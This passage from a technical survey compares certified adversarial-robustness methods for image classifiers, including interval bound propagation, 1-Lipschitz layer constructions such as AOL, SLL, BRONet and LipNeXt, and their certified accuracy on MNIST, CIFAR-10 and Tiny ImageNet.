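| IBP | 98.52 / 94.00 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.94 / 93.25 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 98.75 / 93.55 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.66 / 93.73 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
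| CC-Dist | – | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| SortNet | – | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

On MNIST, plain IBP does as well as its successors, and Kaulen and colleagues think methods of this kind have probably reached their limit there. Every image certified at radius 0.3 is also certified at radius 0.1, so the IBP network's certified accuracy at 0.1 is at least 94.00%.

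Methods that combine IBP with attacks lead on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet. The three best CIFAR-10 results at 2/255 differ by less than the variation between training runs. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy and CC-Dist has the highest clean accuracy. SortNet leads on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by almost five percentage points, and De Palma notes that extra generated training images can improve SortNet's result.

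Better verification would not close the gap between CC-Dist and SortNet at 8/255, because the CC-Dist networks are not robust enough. They average 35.1% certified accuracy and 36.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Even a perfect verifier could therefore certify at most 36.4%, below SortNet's 40.4%. Their adversarially trained teacher has 78.2% clean accuracy and 41.6% under AutoAttack, so training for certification loses much of the accuracy that this architecture can reach.

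In De Palma's CIFAR-10 experiments, MTL-IBP gives the IBP loss a weight of α = 0.004 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. At the small radius, the network can stay close to an adversarially trained one, and branch and bound can still certify most of the images that withstand attack. At the large radius, the boxes are wider and training has to rely much more on the IBP loss. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation there. SortNet must be 1-Lipschitz at every radius, which may explain why its clean accuracy is so much lower than that of the other recent methods at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet.

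Differences in tuning make the comparison less certain. Kaulen and colleagues raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 67.60% to 76.33% and its certified accuracy from 57.11% to 60.94%, mainly by choosing better settings. *CTBENCH* (2024) likewise found that the advantage of newer methods shrinks when older ones are tuned as carefully. The SortNet figures date from 2022 and did not come from the same search for better settings, so part of SortNet's deficit at small radii may be due to tuning.

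All the IBP-based figures in the table are probably somewhat too high as estimates for new images, because the researchers chose their settings using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on held-out training images instead, the CIFAR-10 results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255.

The ranking also depends on the time allowed for each certificate. SortNet needs one forward pass, while De Palma allows branch and bound up to 600 seconds per image and acknowledges that it can't run in real time. With only the fast verifier, the MTL-IBP network that reached 63.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 certifies 51.4% of images, less than SortNet's 56.9%.

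## Layers with a built-in Lipschitz limit

A penalty discourages a large Lipschitz constant but doesn't rule one out. The main alternative is to build every layer so that its constant cannot exceed 1, whatever its parameters are. The whole network is then 1-Lipschitz, and every certified radius is at least the margin divided by √2.

Training adjusts a free matrix V, and a fixed formula turns V into the weight matrix W that the layer applies. The formula is differentiable, so it works with ordinary optimisers and losses. This approach has no penalty weight to choose, and the limit holds at every step of training. In most designs, the program can compute W once after training and store it.

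The simplest formula is W = V / ‖V‖, but it has to be applied during training. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, point out that rescaling a trained network shrinks the range of its outputs. As with a penalty, smaller outputs alone don't enlarge the certified radii.

### Layers that shrink signals and gradients

A 1-Lipschitz layer can still shrink most of its input. The matrix diag(1, 0.5) has spectral norm 1, but ten such layers in a row shrink the second coordinate by a factor of 1,024. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training, multiplies by the transposes of the same matrices in reverse order, so the gradients shrink too. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) explains that the layers nearest the image receive very small gradients,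 which makes training slow and difficult.

Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. All their singular values are 1, so they can change a vector's direction but not its length. Most constructions therefore aim for orthogonal or nearly orthogonal matrices.

### Rescaling the columns

Prach and Lampert's construction, AOL, starts from any matrix P and rescales its columns:

W = PD, where D is diagonal and Dii = 1 / √(Σ |PᵀP|ij, summed over j).

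Entry ij of PᵀP is the inner product of columns i and j of P, so a column shrinks more if it is long or overlaps strongly with other columns.

One can check by hand that W never lengthens a vector. Take any v of length 1, and write M = PᵀP and u = Dv. Then

‖Wv‖² = uᵀMu ≤ Σ |Mij| · |ui| · |uj| ≤ Σ |Mij| · (ui² + uj²)/2,

where the sums run over all i and j, and the last step uses 2ab ≤ a² + b². Because M is symmetric, the right-hand side equals Σ ui² · (Σ |Mij| over j). The inner sum is 1/Dii² and ui is Dii · vi, so the total is Σ vi² = 1.

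For the matrix P with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the sums are 2 and 3, and W has rows (0.71, 0.58) and (0, 0.58). The singular values of W are 1 and 0.41, so it reaches the Lipschitz limit of 1 in one direction but not in the other. If the columns of P are orthogonal and nonzero, every singular value of W is 1. Prach and Lampert observe that training moves towards such matrices without anything added to encourage it, because other matrices produce a smaller range of outputs and so a higher loss.

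AOL also works for convolutions, with one scaling factor per input channel (a channel is one of the values stored at each position). The factors depend only on the kernel, the layer's small array of weights, so computing them takes the same amount of work for any image size.

### Orthogonal matrices from free parameters

Other constructions make W exactly orthogonal. For any square matrix V, the matrix A = V − Vᵀ is skew-symmetric, which means that Aᵀ = −A. Its exponential is

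exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal. The Cayley transform uses a matrix inverse instead of an infinite series:

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

If A has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), the Cayley transform gives W with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The rows of W are perpendicular and have length 1, so W is a rotation.

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal because the kernel's positions overlap, so an orthogonal kernel matrix isn't generally enough. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) applies a skew-symmetric convolution repeatedly and adds the results, weighted as in the exponential series. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) reports that SOC uses five terms in training and twelve for predictions. Cayley convolutions use the Fourier transform, which splits an image into spatial frequencies.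 A convolution that wraps around the image's edges multiplies the channel values at each frequency by a separate small matrix, and the Cayley transform makes each of these matrices orthogonal.

### Layers that contain their own activation

SLL, which *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) introduced, is a residual layer with a built-in activation. Apart from some extra learned scaling factors, it computes

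x − 2WᵀD² ReLU(Wx + b),

where D is the AOL scaling for the columns of Wᵀ. Bounding the two terms separately could give a constant as large as 3, but the layer is 1-Lipschitz. Its matrix of derivatives is

I − 2(WᵀD) S (WᵀD)ᵀ,

where S is diagonal, with 1 for each active neuron and 0 for the others. The AOL proof shows that WᵀD has norm at most 1, so the matrix after the minus sign has eigenvalues between 0 and 2. The whole matrix is symmetric with eigenvalues between −1 and 1, and therefore has norm at most 1. In one dimension with W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero.

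Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, put the activation between two matrices instead:

√2 · AᵀΨ σ(√2 · Ψ⁻¹Bx + b).

Here Ψ is a positive diagonal matrix, and a Cayley transform produces A and B such that AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. They prove that this "sandwich" layer is 1-Lipschitz for any activation σ whose slope is between 0 and 1, and that networks of these layers cover exactly the plain networks that LipSDP, the semidefinite method described earlier, can certify for a chosen constant.

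A limit on each weight matrix would exclude many of those networks. In the earlier diagonal example, both matrices have norm 10, but LipSDP proves a Lipschitz constant of 1, so sandwich layers with a limit of 1 can represent the network.

### Why ReLU wastes the allowance

A Lipschitz certificate equals the true distance to the decision boundary only if the score difference falls at the maximum permitted rate all the way there. ReLU makes this difficult because it sets negative values to zero, turning (3, −4), of length 5, into (3, 0), of length 3. If half the neurons in each layer are off and the gradient is spread evenly across each layer's neurons, ten layers shorten the gradient by a factor of about 32, even with orthogonal weight matrices.

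GroupSort, which Anil, Lucas and Grosse introduced in 2019, divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and turns each pair (a, b) into (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves the length of both the signal and the gradient.

A ReLU network can compute the absolute value |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but both weight matrices then have norm √2, so the product bound is 2. A MaxMin network can compute |x| with matrices of norm 1. The first layer produces (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2 to give |x|. According to Brau and colleagues, Anil and colleagues proved that norm-limited ReLU networks cannot represent |x| while preserving the gradient's length.

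Singla and colleagues generalise MaxMin to the Householder activation, which leaves a vector unchanged on one side of a learned plane and reflects it on the other. MaxMin is the case where the plane is a = b.

### Which functions these networks can represent

Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any scalar 1-Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues caution that this proof uses the l-infinity norm and doesn't carry over directly to l2. In 2025, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb showed that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can also approximate any scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a compact set, such as the set of all images with pixel values from 0 to 1. In the one-dimensional SLL layer above, the residual connection restores the slope that ReLU removes, which gives some intuition for this result.

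This result means that, for two classes, a 1-Lipschitz network can in principle approximate the signed distance to the decision boundary, which is similar to the distance-based score in Leino and colleagues' proof about global bounds. Its certificates are then close to the true distances. Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent theorem for classifiers with more than two classes, which need several outputs.

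As with that proof, training may not find such a function. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) proposes an alternative to MaxMin and notes that 1-Lipschitz networks generally seem to have more trouble fitting their training images than generalising to new ones.

### LiResNet and the EMMA loss

Hu, Fredrikson and three colleagues designed LiResNet in 2023. It still controls the Lipschitz constant with a penalty, but later designs with a built-in limit use its layout and training loss. Each main layer is the identity plus a learned convolution, with no activation before the sum. This makes the layer a single linear map, so power iteration can estimate its norm directly, without the loose bound of ordinary residual blocks.

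LiResNet's loss, EMMA, is a variant of Lipschitz-margin training. It sets the margin for each wrong class separately on each image, rather than using the same margin for all of them, so that training enforces a large radius mainly against wrong classes that are close to the correct one.

### BRONet and logit annealing

BRONet, the network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, replaces most of LiResNet's penalised convolutions with orthogonal ones. It builds each orthogonal matrix from a free matrix V with fewer columns than rows:

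W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The product V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space that the columns of V span. The matrix W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ subtracts this projection twice, which reverses that part of the vector and leaves the rest unchanged, so the length stays the same. For V = (1, −1)ᵀ, W swaps the two coordinates. The matrix to invert, VᵀV, is only as wide as V, which saves time and memory, and the calculation doesn't use a truncated series. One such layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, since W is always symmetric and most rotations are not. For convolutions, BRONet applies the formula at each spatial frequency.

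When there are many classes, requiring the last layer's rows to be orthogonal is too restrictive, because turning one row to raise its class's score forces the other rows to turn as well. Singla and colleagues require only that each row have length 1, and divide the difference between two classes' scores by the length of the difference between their rows. On CIFAR-100, this raised both the clean and the certified accuracy of a 15-layer network by almost five percentage points. BRONet uses the same last layer.

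With the Lipschitz constant fixed, training can enlarge the certified radii only by enlarging the margins. Singla and colleagues subtract a multiple of the certified radius from the loss of each correctly classified image. This term pushes equally hard on every correctly classified image, however safe it already is, and switches off abruptly for misclassified ones. The logit annealing loss instead reduces the pressure on an image as its margin grows:

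loss = −T · (1 − p)^β · log p.

Here p is the probability of the true class after subtracting an offset ξ from its score and dividing all the scores by T. The usual settings are T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. With β = 0, the loss is an ordinary cross-entropy with an offset. For two classes, the loss falls at the following rates as the margin increases:

| Margin | Certified radius (margin / √2) | Rate with β = 0 | Rate with β = 5 |
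|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 1.26 |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 2.0 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

Logit annealing shifts training towards images with small margins. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the added radius term and 0.284 with logit annealing.

### LipNeXt

Hu and colleagues removed the formula between the free parameters and the weights. LipNeXt starts with orthogonal matrices and moves only between orthogonal matrices, using the update

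new X = X · exp(Δ),

where Δ is a small skew-symmetric matrix that the program computes from the gradient. Since exp(Δ) is orthogonal, so is the product. Because Δ is usually tiny, two or three terms after I are often enough to approximate the exponential. With two terms, which LipNeXt uses only when the norm of Δ is below 0.05, an update can stretch a vector by about two parts in ten million. These errors accumulate, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

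This kind of update has no known equivalent for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt uses no convolutions. Each block rotates the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one position up, down, left or right, and then reverses the rotation. The shifts let neighbouring positions exchange information without changing the signal's norm. Shifting none or all of the channels lowered accuracy.

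Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. This is true for kernels much smaller than the image, but the theorem doesn't include that condition. On a ring of four pixels, for example, the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) also preserves length. The error doesn't affect LipNeXt's guarantee, which only requires that shifts preserve length.

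LipNeXt's activation takes the absolute value of some channels, three quarters by default, and leaves the rest unchanged. This is closely related to MaxMin. Rotating a pair (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2), taking the absolute value of the first entry and rotating back gives (max(a, b), min(a, b)).

### Why standard attention is not Lipschitz

Transformers, which dominate large-scale image and language modelling, rely on attention. An attention layer represents an image as a list of vectors called tokens, applies a linear map to each, and replaces each token with a weighted average of the results. The weights come from inner products between tokens, so a token's value affects both the vectors being averaged and their weights.

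Suppose the tokens are the single numbers x, a and −a, and all learned matrices are 1. The new value of the first token is

(x·exp(x²) + a·exp(ax) − a·exp(−ax)) / (exp(x²) + exp(ax) + exp(−ax)).

At x = 0, its slope is (1 + 2a²)/3. This is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, so no single constant covers all inputs. Pixel values are bounded, so the constant is finite over actual images, but it can still be very large.

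Some researchers have replaced the inner product in attention with a negative squared distance or a scaled cosine similarity, which can give the layer a finite Lipschitz constant. With the squared distance, the bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### When a penalty is still preferable

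Prach and colleagues compared seven built-in constructions using the same architecture, loss and training time. Their comparison shows the resources the constructions require, but not whether they outperform a penalty, because it did not include a penalised network.

Their computation formulas give a rough idea of the extra work. For a 3 × 3 convolution with 512 channels, 32 × 32 positions and a batch of 256 images, computing the weights adds about 2% for AOL and 22% for the Cayley transform to the work of applying the convolution to the batch. LOT, which finds an inverse matrix square root by repeated approximation, needs about nine times as much work as the convolution itself. SOC adds little work on the weights but applies several convolutions to every image. A penalty needs only power iteration, and each round adds less than 1% because it passes a single vector through the layer and back.

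*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* compared penalised convolutions with six kinds of layer with a built-in Lipschitz limit, all in the LiResNet architecture. On CIFAR-10 with extra generated images, the penalised version certified 78.1% at 36/255. BRONet's layers certified 78.3%, and the other five certified between 76.4% and 78.2%. Some of the built-in versions had fewer layers so that they would fit in memory.

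A penalty is therefore still reasonable when memory is limited or the network needs ordinary convolutions. It can also be useful in part of a network. BRONet penalises its first layer, and six more on ImageNet, because its designers found that flexible limits in the early layers helped training.

Built-in limits have a clearer advantage in very large networks, which usually train with 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. Hu and colleagues found that LiResNet, whose loss contains a product of layer constants, occasionally produced numbers too large for this format. LipNeXt trained stably with 16-bit numbers. A LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, compared with 5.3 minutes for a LiResNet with 51 million.

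## Certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

On all three datasets, at their usual l2 radii, Fazlyab and colleagues compared CRM, their loss based on the certified radius, with ordinary training, GloRo and the local Lipschitz bounds of Huang and colleagues. Within each dataset, the networks in the table have the same number and width of layers, with about 2.0 million parameters for MNIST, 0.7 million for CIFAR-10 and 4.3 million for Tiny ImageNet.

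| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | ordinary | 99.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| | GloRo | 92.9% | 68.9% | 50.1% |
| | local bounds | 96.3% | 78.2% | 55.8% |
| | CRM | 96.27% | 88.04% | 63.37% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | ordinary | 87.5% | 32.5% | 0.0% |
| | GloRo | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| | local bounds, capped ReLU | 70.7% | 64.8% | 54.3% |
| | local bounds, MaxMin | 77.4% | 70.4% | 60.7% |
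| | CRM | 74.82% | 72.31% | 64.16% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 36/255 | ordinary | 35.9% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| | GloRo | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |
| | local bounds, capped ReLU | 30.8% | 28.4% | 20.7% |
| | local bounds, MaxMin | 36.9% | 33.3% | 23.4% |
| | CRM | 23.97% | 23.04% | 17.98% |

Ordinary training certifies no images on any of the datasets. The other methods are compared on matching layers, but the comparison is not fully controlled, because Fazlyab and colleagues trained the CRM networks themselves and took the competing methods' figures from earlier papers. The rows can therefore differ in activation, data augmentation, training length and attack settings as well as in the loss. For the two colour datasets, CRM training used randomly rotated and shifted copies of the training images, but no artificially generated images.

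### MNIST

The GloRo row for MNIST conflicts with the paper that introduced GloRo. For the same layout and radius, Leino and colleagues report 62.8% certified accuracy rather than the row's 50.1%, and 81.9% PGD accuracy rather than 68.9%. The figures almost certainly come from two different trained networks, because a tighter certificate could raise certified accuracy but would not change PGD accuracy. The two papers agree on GloRo's certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

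The most likely difference is the activation function. Leino and colleagues replaced ReLU with activations that sort pairs of values. Fazlyab and colleagues don't say which activation they used to get 50.1%, but the result is consistent with a ReLU network. In Huang and colleagues' networks, replacing a capped ReLU with MaxMin raised certified accuracy by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 points on Tiny ImageNet.

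Fazlyab and colleagues report that CRM beats the best earlier result on MNIST by 7.5 points, but its certified accuracy is only 0.6 points above the 62.8% that Leino and colleagues published for GloRo. That gap is smaller than the difference between two CRM runs with the same listed settings, which certified 63.37% and 61.98%.

However, CRM achieves this with ReLU. If the 50.1% comes from a ReLU network, CRM beats GloRo by 13 points when both use ReLU and roughly equals it when GloRo uses the better activation. CRM can't simply switch to MaxMin, because the LipLT bound it uses requires an activation that acts on each value separately.

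The more recent BRONet and LipNeXt papers give no MNIST results. As of December 2026, CRM's 63.4% still seems to be the highest certified accuracy from a Lipschitz bound at radius 1.58. The two-layer curvature-trained network described earlier certifies 69.8%, though only against the runner-up class.

### CIFAR-10

CRM's 64.16% on CIFAR-10 was the highest figure in Fazlyab and colleagues' comparison, which included several 1-Lipschitz networks and left out the largest ones. The biggest SLL network certifies 64.8%, but it has 236 million parameters, more than 300 times as many as the CRM network, so CRM's result is very good for its size.

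The result also covers only one radius. In the CIFAR-10 runs, CRM's loss stops rewarding increases in an image's certified radius once it exceeds 0.2. The next radius that papers usually report is 72/255, or about 0.28, so the loss does not directly train the network to certify images at that radius.

All the larger networks in the next table have 1-Lipschitz layers except LiResNet, which uses a penalty. None of them was trained on generated images. The first five rows are named after layer constructions described earlier.

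| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC, 20 layers | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| LOT, 20 layers | 18 million | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
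| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, smaller | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, larger | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

The larger LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracy at radius 36/255, the smaller LipNeXt at 72/255, and AOL at 108/255. Hu and colleagues name AOL as the only exception to LipNeXt's lead, but SLL also certifies more images than either LipNeXt at the largest radius.

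Hu and colleagues found that enlarging LipNeXt further kept raising clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network's robustness improves on its training images but gets worse on new ones, and they blame the small training set, which for CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images. The usual remedy is to add images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The next table shows results with such images. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* used a set of four million generated images for BRONet.

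| Network, with generated images | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 83 million | 87.0% | 78.1% | 66.1% | 53.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The largest LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracy at all three radii, and its January 2026 results appear to be the best deterministic l2 results on CIFAR-10 as of December 2026. With generated images, increasing the network's size no longer lowers certified accuracy at the larger radii.

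### Tiny ImageNet

In the opening table, CRM has the highest certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but the lowest of the four robust networks on Tiny ImageNet. Fazlyab and colleagues describe their result as on par with the state of the art, although CRM's 17.98% is more than five points below the 23.4% for local bounds with MaxMin.

CRM is limited by its network's low accuracy rather than by its certificates. The network classifies only 23.97% of the images correctly, although the certificates cover 75% of those, compared with 63% for both GloRo and local bounds with MaxMin. Its PGD accuracy is 23.04%, so even an exact certificate could not bring its certified accuracy up to 23.4%.

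The layers can reach higher clean accuracy, since the same network reached 41.2% with the weaker penalty described earlier, but it then certified no images. Fazlyab and colleagues list 13 settings for this dataset. Two certified no images, and the other eleven had clean accuracies between 16.9% and 25.3% and certified accuracies between 14.4% and 18.1%. None came close to GloRo's combination of 35.5% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy.

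ReLU is probably part of the reason, because switching to MaxMin raised the clean accuracy of Huang and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet network from 30.8% to 36.9%. The Lipschitz bound may also contribute, because CRM uses a cruder bound for the last layer on this dataset, and with a looser bound, training has to flatten the scores more to certify the same radius. But GloRo performs adequately with a plain product bound, so looseness can't be the whole explanation.

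The CRM loss may also suit Tiny ImageNet poorly, because it rewards a larger radius only on images that the network already classifies correctly. Judging by test accuracy, that is about three quarters of the images on CIFAR-10 but only a quarter on Tiny ImageNet. This could be one reason why CRM needs a penalty weight of 150 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 15 on CIFAR-10.

Later networks do much better, again without generated images. BRONet appears twice in the table, with and without the logit annealing loss.

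| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLL | 1.1 billion | 32.1% | 23.2% | 16.8% | 12.0% |
| Sandwich layers | 39 million | 33.4% | 24.7% | 18.1% | 13.4% |
| LiResNet | 83 or 133 million | 40.9% | 26.2% | 15.7% | 8.9% |
| BRONet, without logit annealing | 75 million | 40.5% | 26.9% | 17.1% | 10.1% |
| BRONet, with logit annealing | 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
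| LipNeXt, smaller | 64 million | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| LipNeXt, larger | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

Two papers list the LiResNet result, but the BRONet paper puts the network at 133 million parameters and the LipNeXt paper puts it at 83 million.

The larger LipNeXt leads at every radius, and this too appears to be the best published result as of December 2026. It certifies 35.0% of the images at 36/255, almost as many as the small ordinary network in the opening table classifies correctly without an attack. Neither paper reports Tiny ImageNet results with generated images, so it is unclear whether generated images would help as much there as on CIFAR-10.

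### Where the gains came from

Some pairs of results differ mainly in one respect, so comparing them shows roughly how much each change contributed. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Change | Dataset | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet to BRONet, without logit annealing | CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | −0.4 | +0.7 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
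| Adding logit annealing to BRONet | CIFAR-10 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | +0.7 | +2.1 | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| BRONet to the smaller LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | −0.1 | +0.6 | +2.0 | +3.4 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | +1.3 | +3.0 | +2.8 | +3.1 |
| LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | +3.5 | +2.0 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | +3.0 | +3.0 | +4.1 | +2.8 |
| Adding generated images to BRONet | CIFAR-10 | +5.6 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +12.0 |
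| Adding generated images to the larger LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | +3.2 | +6.0 | +9.2 | +11.6 |

Generated images made by far the largest difference on CIFAR-10, and helped more at larger radii. When they were added to BRONet's training, the batch size was also increased and weight decay was removed. Brau and colleagues cite a gain of up to eight points in certified accuracy from generated images, which matches the gain at 36/255 but is smaller than the gains at larger radii.

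The type of layer matters much less. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, a small ten-layer network on Tiny ImageNet reached a certified accuracy at 36/255 of 26.5% with SOC layers, 27.9% with LOT layers and 28.1% with BRONet's layers. The wider versions of the LOT network ran out of memory.

The loss had a clearer effect in the same small network with BRONet's layers. Replacing cross-entropy with logit annealing raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 62.1% to 63.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.3% to 28.1% on Tiny ImageNet. At 108/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 29.2% to 32.6%. In the full BRONet, however, logit annealing slightly lowered certified accuracy at that radius, so the benefit depends on the network as well as the dataset.

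LipNeXt's architecture is a more likely source of its advantage over BRONet than logit annealing, which LipNeXt doesn't use because it is trained with the older EMMA loss. Hu and colleagues changed one part of the larger LipNeXt at a time and measured certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. The standard version, which shifts a quarter of the channels, certified 73.2%. Shifting none of them gave 53.6%, and shifting all of them gave 67.4%.

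Their other changes each lowered certified accuracy by about one point or less. It was 72.3% without the step that restores exact orthogonality after each pass through the data, 72.1% without the learned values that encode each position in the image, and 72.7% with MaxMin as the activation.

The effect of size depends on the dataset and the architecture. Quadrupling LipNeXt's parameters raised certified accuracy at every radius on Tiny ImageNet but lowered it at the two larger radii on CIFAR-10. Enlarging BRONet from 37 to 68 million parameters, though, raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.9 points at 36/255 and 1.8 points at 108/255. Size alone can't make up for a weaker design. On Tiny ImageNet, the SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters certifies fewer images than the network of sandwich layers with 39 million.

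### What happens to the uncertified images

An image may lack a certificate because the network misclassifies it without an attack, or because an attack changes the prediction. The remaining uncertified images are undecided, because both the attack and the proof fail.

The table divides the test images into these groups. The CRM figures use PGD, while the BRONet figures use AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. The BRONet figures are for the 37-million-parameter version on CIFAR-10 and its Tiny ImageNet counterpart.

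| Network and dataset | Radius | Misclassified without attack | Attack succeeds | Undecided | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRM, MNIST | 1.58 | 3.7% | 8.2% | 24.7% | 63.4% |
| CRM, CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 25.2% | 2.5% | 8.2% | 64.2% |
| CRM, Tiny ImageNet | 36/255 | 76.0% | 0.9% | 5.1% | 18.0% |
| BRONet, CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 18.9% | 5.0% | 6.2% | 69.9% |
| | 72/255 | 18.9% | 11.4% | 14.4% | 55.3% |
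| | 108/255 | 18.9% | 18.5% | 22.2% | 40.4% |
| BRONet, Tiny ImageNet | 36/255 | 59.0% | 4.7% | 7.1% | 29.2% |
| | 72/255 | 59.0% | 9.3% | 12.0% | 19.7% |
| | 108/255 | 59.0% | 13.5% | 15.2% | 12.3% |

On MNIST, the network classifies almost every unperturbed image correctly, and two thirds of the uncertified images are undecided. A tighter bound could therefore certify many more images, but how many is uncertain because the attack may be weak. Fazlyab and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps of size 0.001 but don't specify how they measure a step. If 0.001 is its l2 length, the attack can move only 0.1 from its starting point, far less than the permitted 1.58. A better attack would then succeed on many of the undecided images.

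At 36/255 on the colour datasets, most of the loss in certified accuracy comes from ordinary misclassification, which accounts for 63% of BRONet's uncertified images on CIFAR-10 and 83% on Tiny ImageNet. A perfect certificate would raise this BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.9% to at most 76.1%, less than the 78.3% that the larger BRONet reached after training on generated images.

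When the radius triples on CIFAR-10, the share of images on which the attack succeeds grows from 5.0% to 18.5%, and the undecided share grows from 6.2% to 22.2%. Of the images that BRONet classifies correctly but can't certify, 53% to 60% withstand the attack on both datasets and at all three radii. The share is higher for CRM, at 75% to 84%, which could reflect a looser bound, a weaker attack or both.

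Hu and colleagues do not report LipNeXt's accuracy under attack, so the same breakdown isn't possible for the current best networks.

### Why the results do not form a single ranking

A certified accuracy is hard to interpret without its radius. CRM certifies about 64% of the images on CIFAR-10 and 63% on MNIST, but the MNIST radius is eleven times larger. Even on one dataset, the choice of radius can change certified accuracy more than years of progress. On CIFAR-10, the larger LipNeXt certifies 11.8 points more than the 2021 Cayley network at 36/255, but its certified accuracy falls by 14.4 points when the radius doubles to 72/255.

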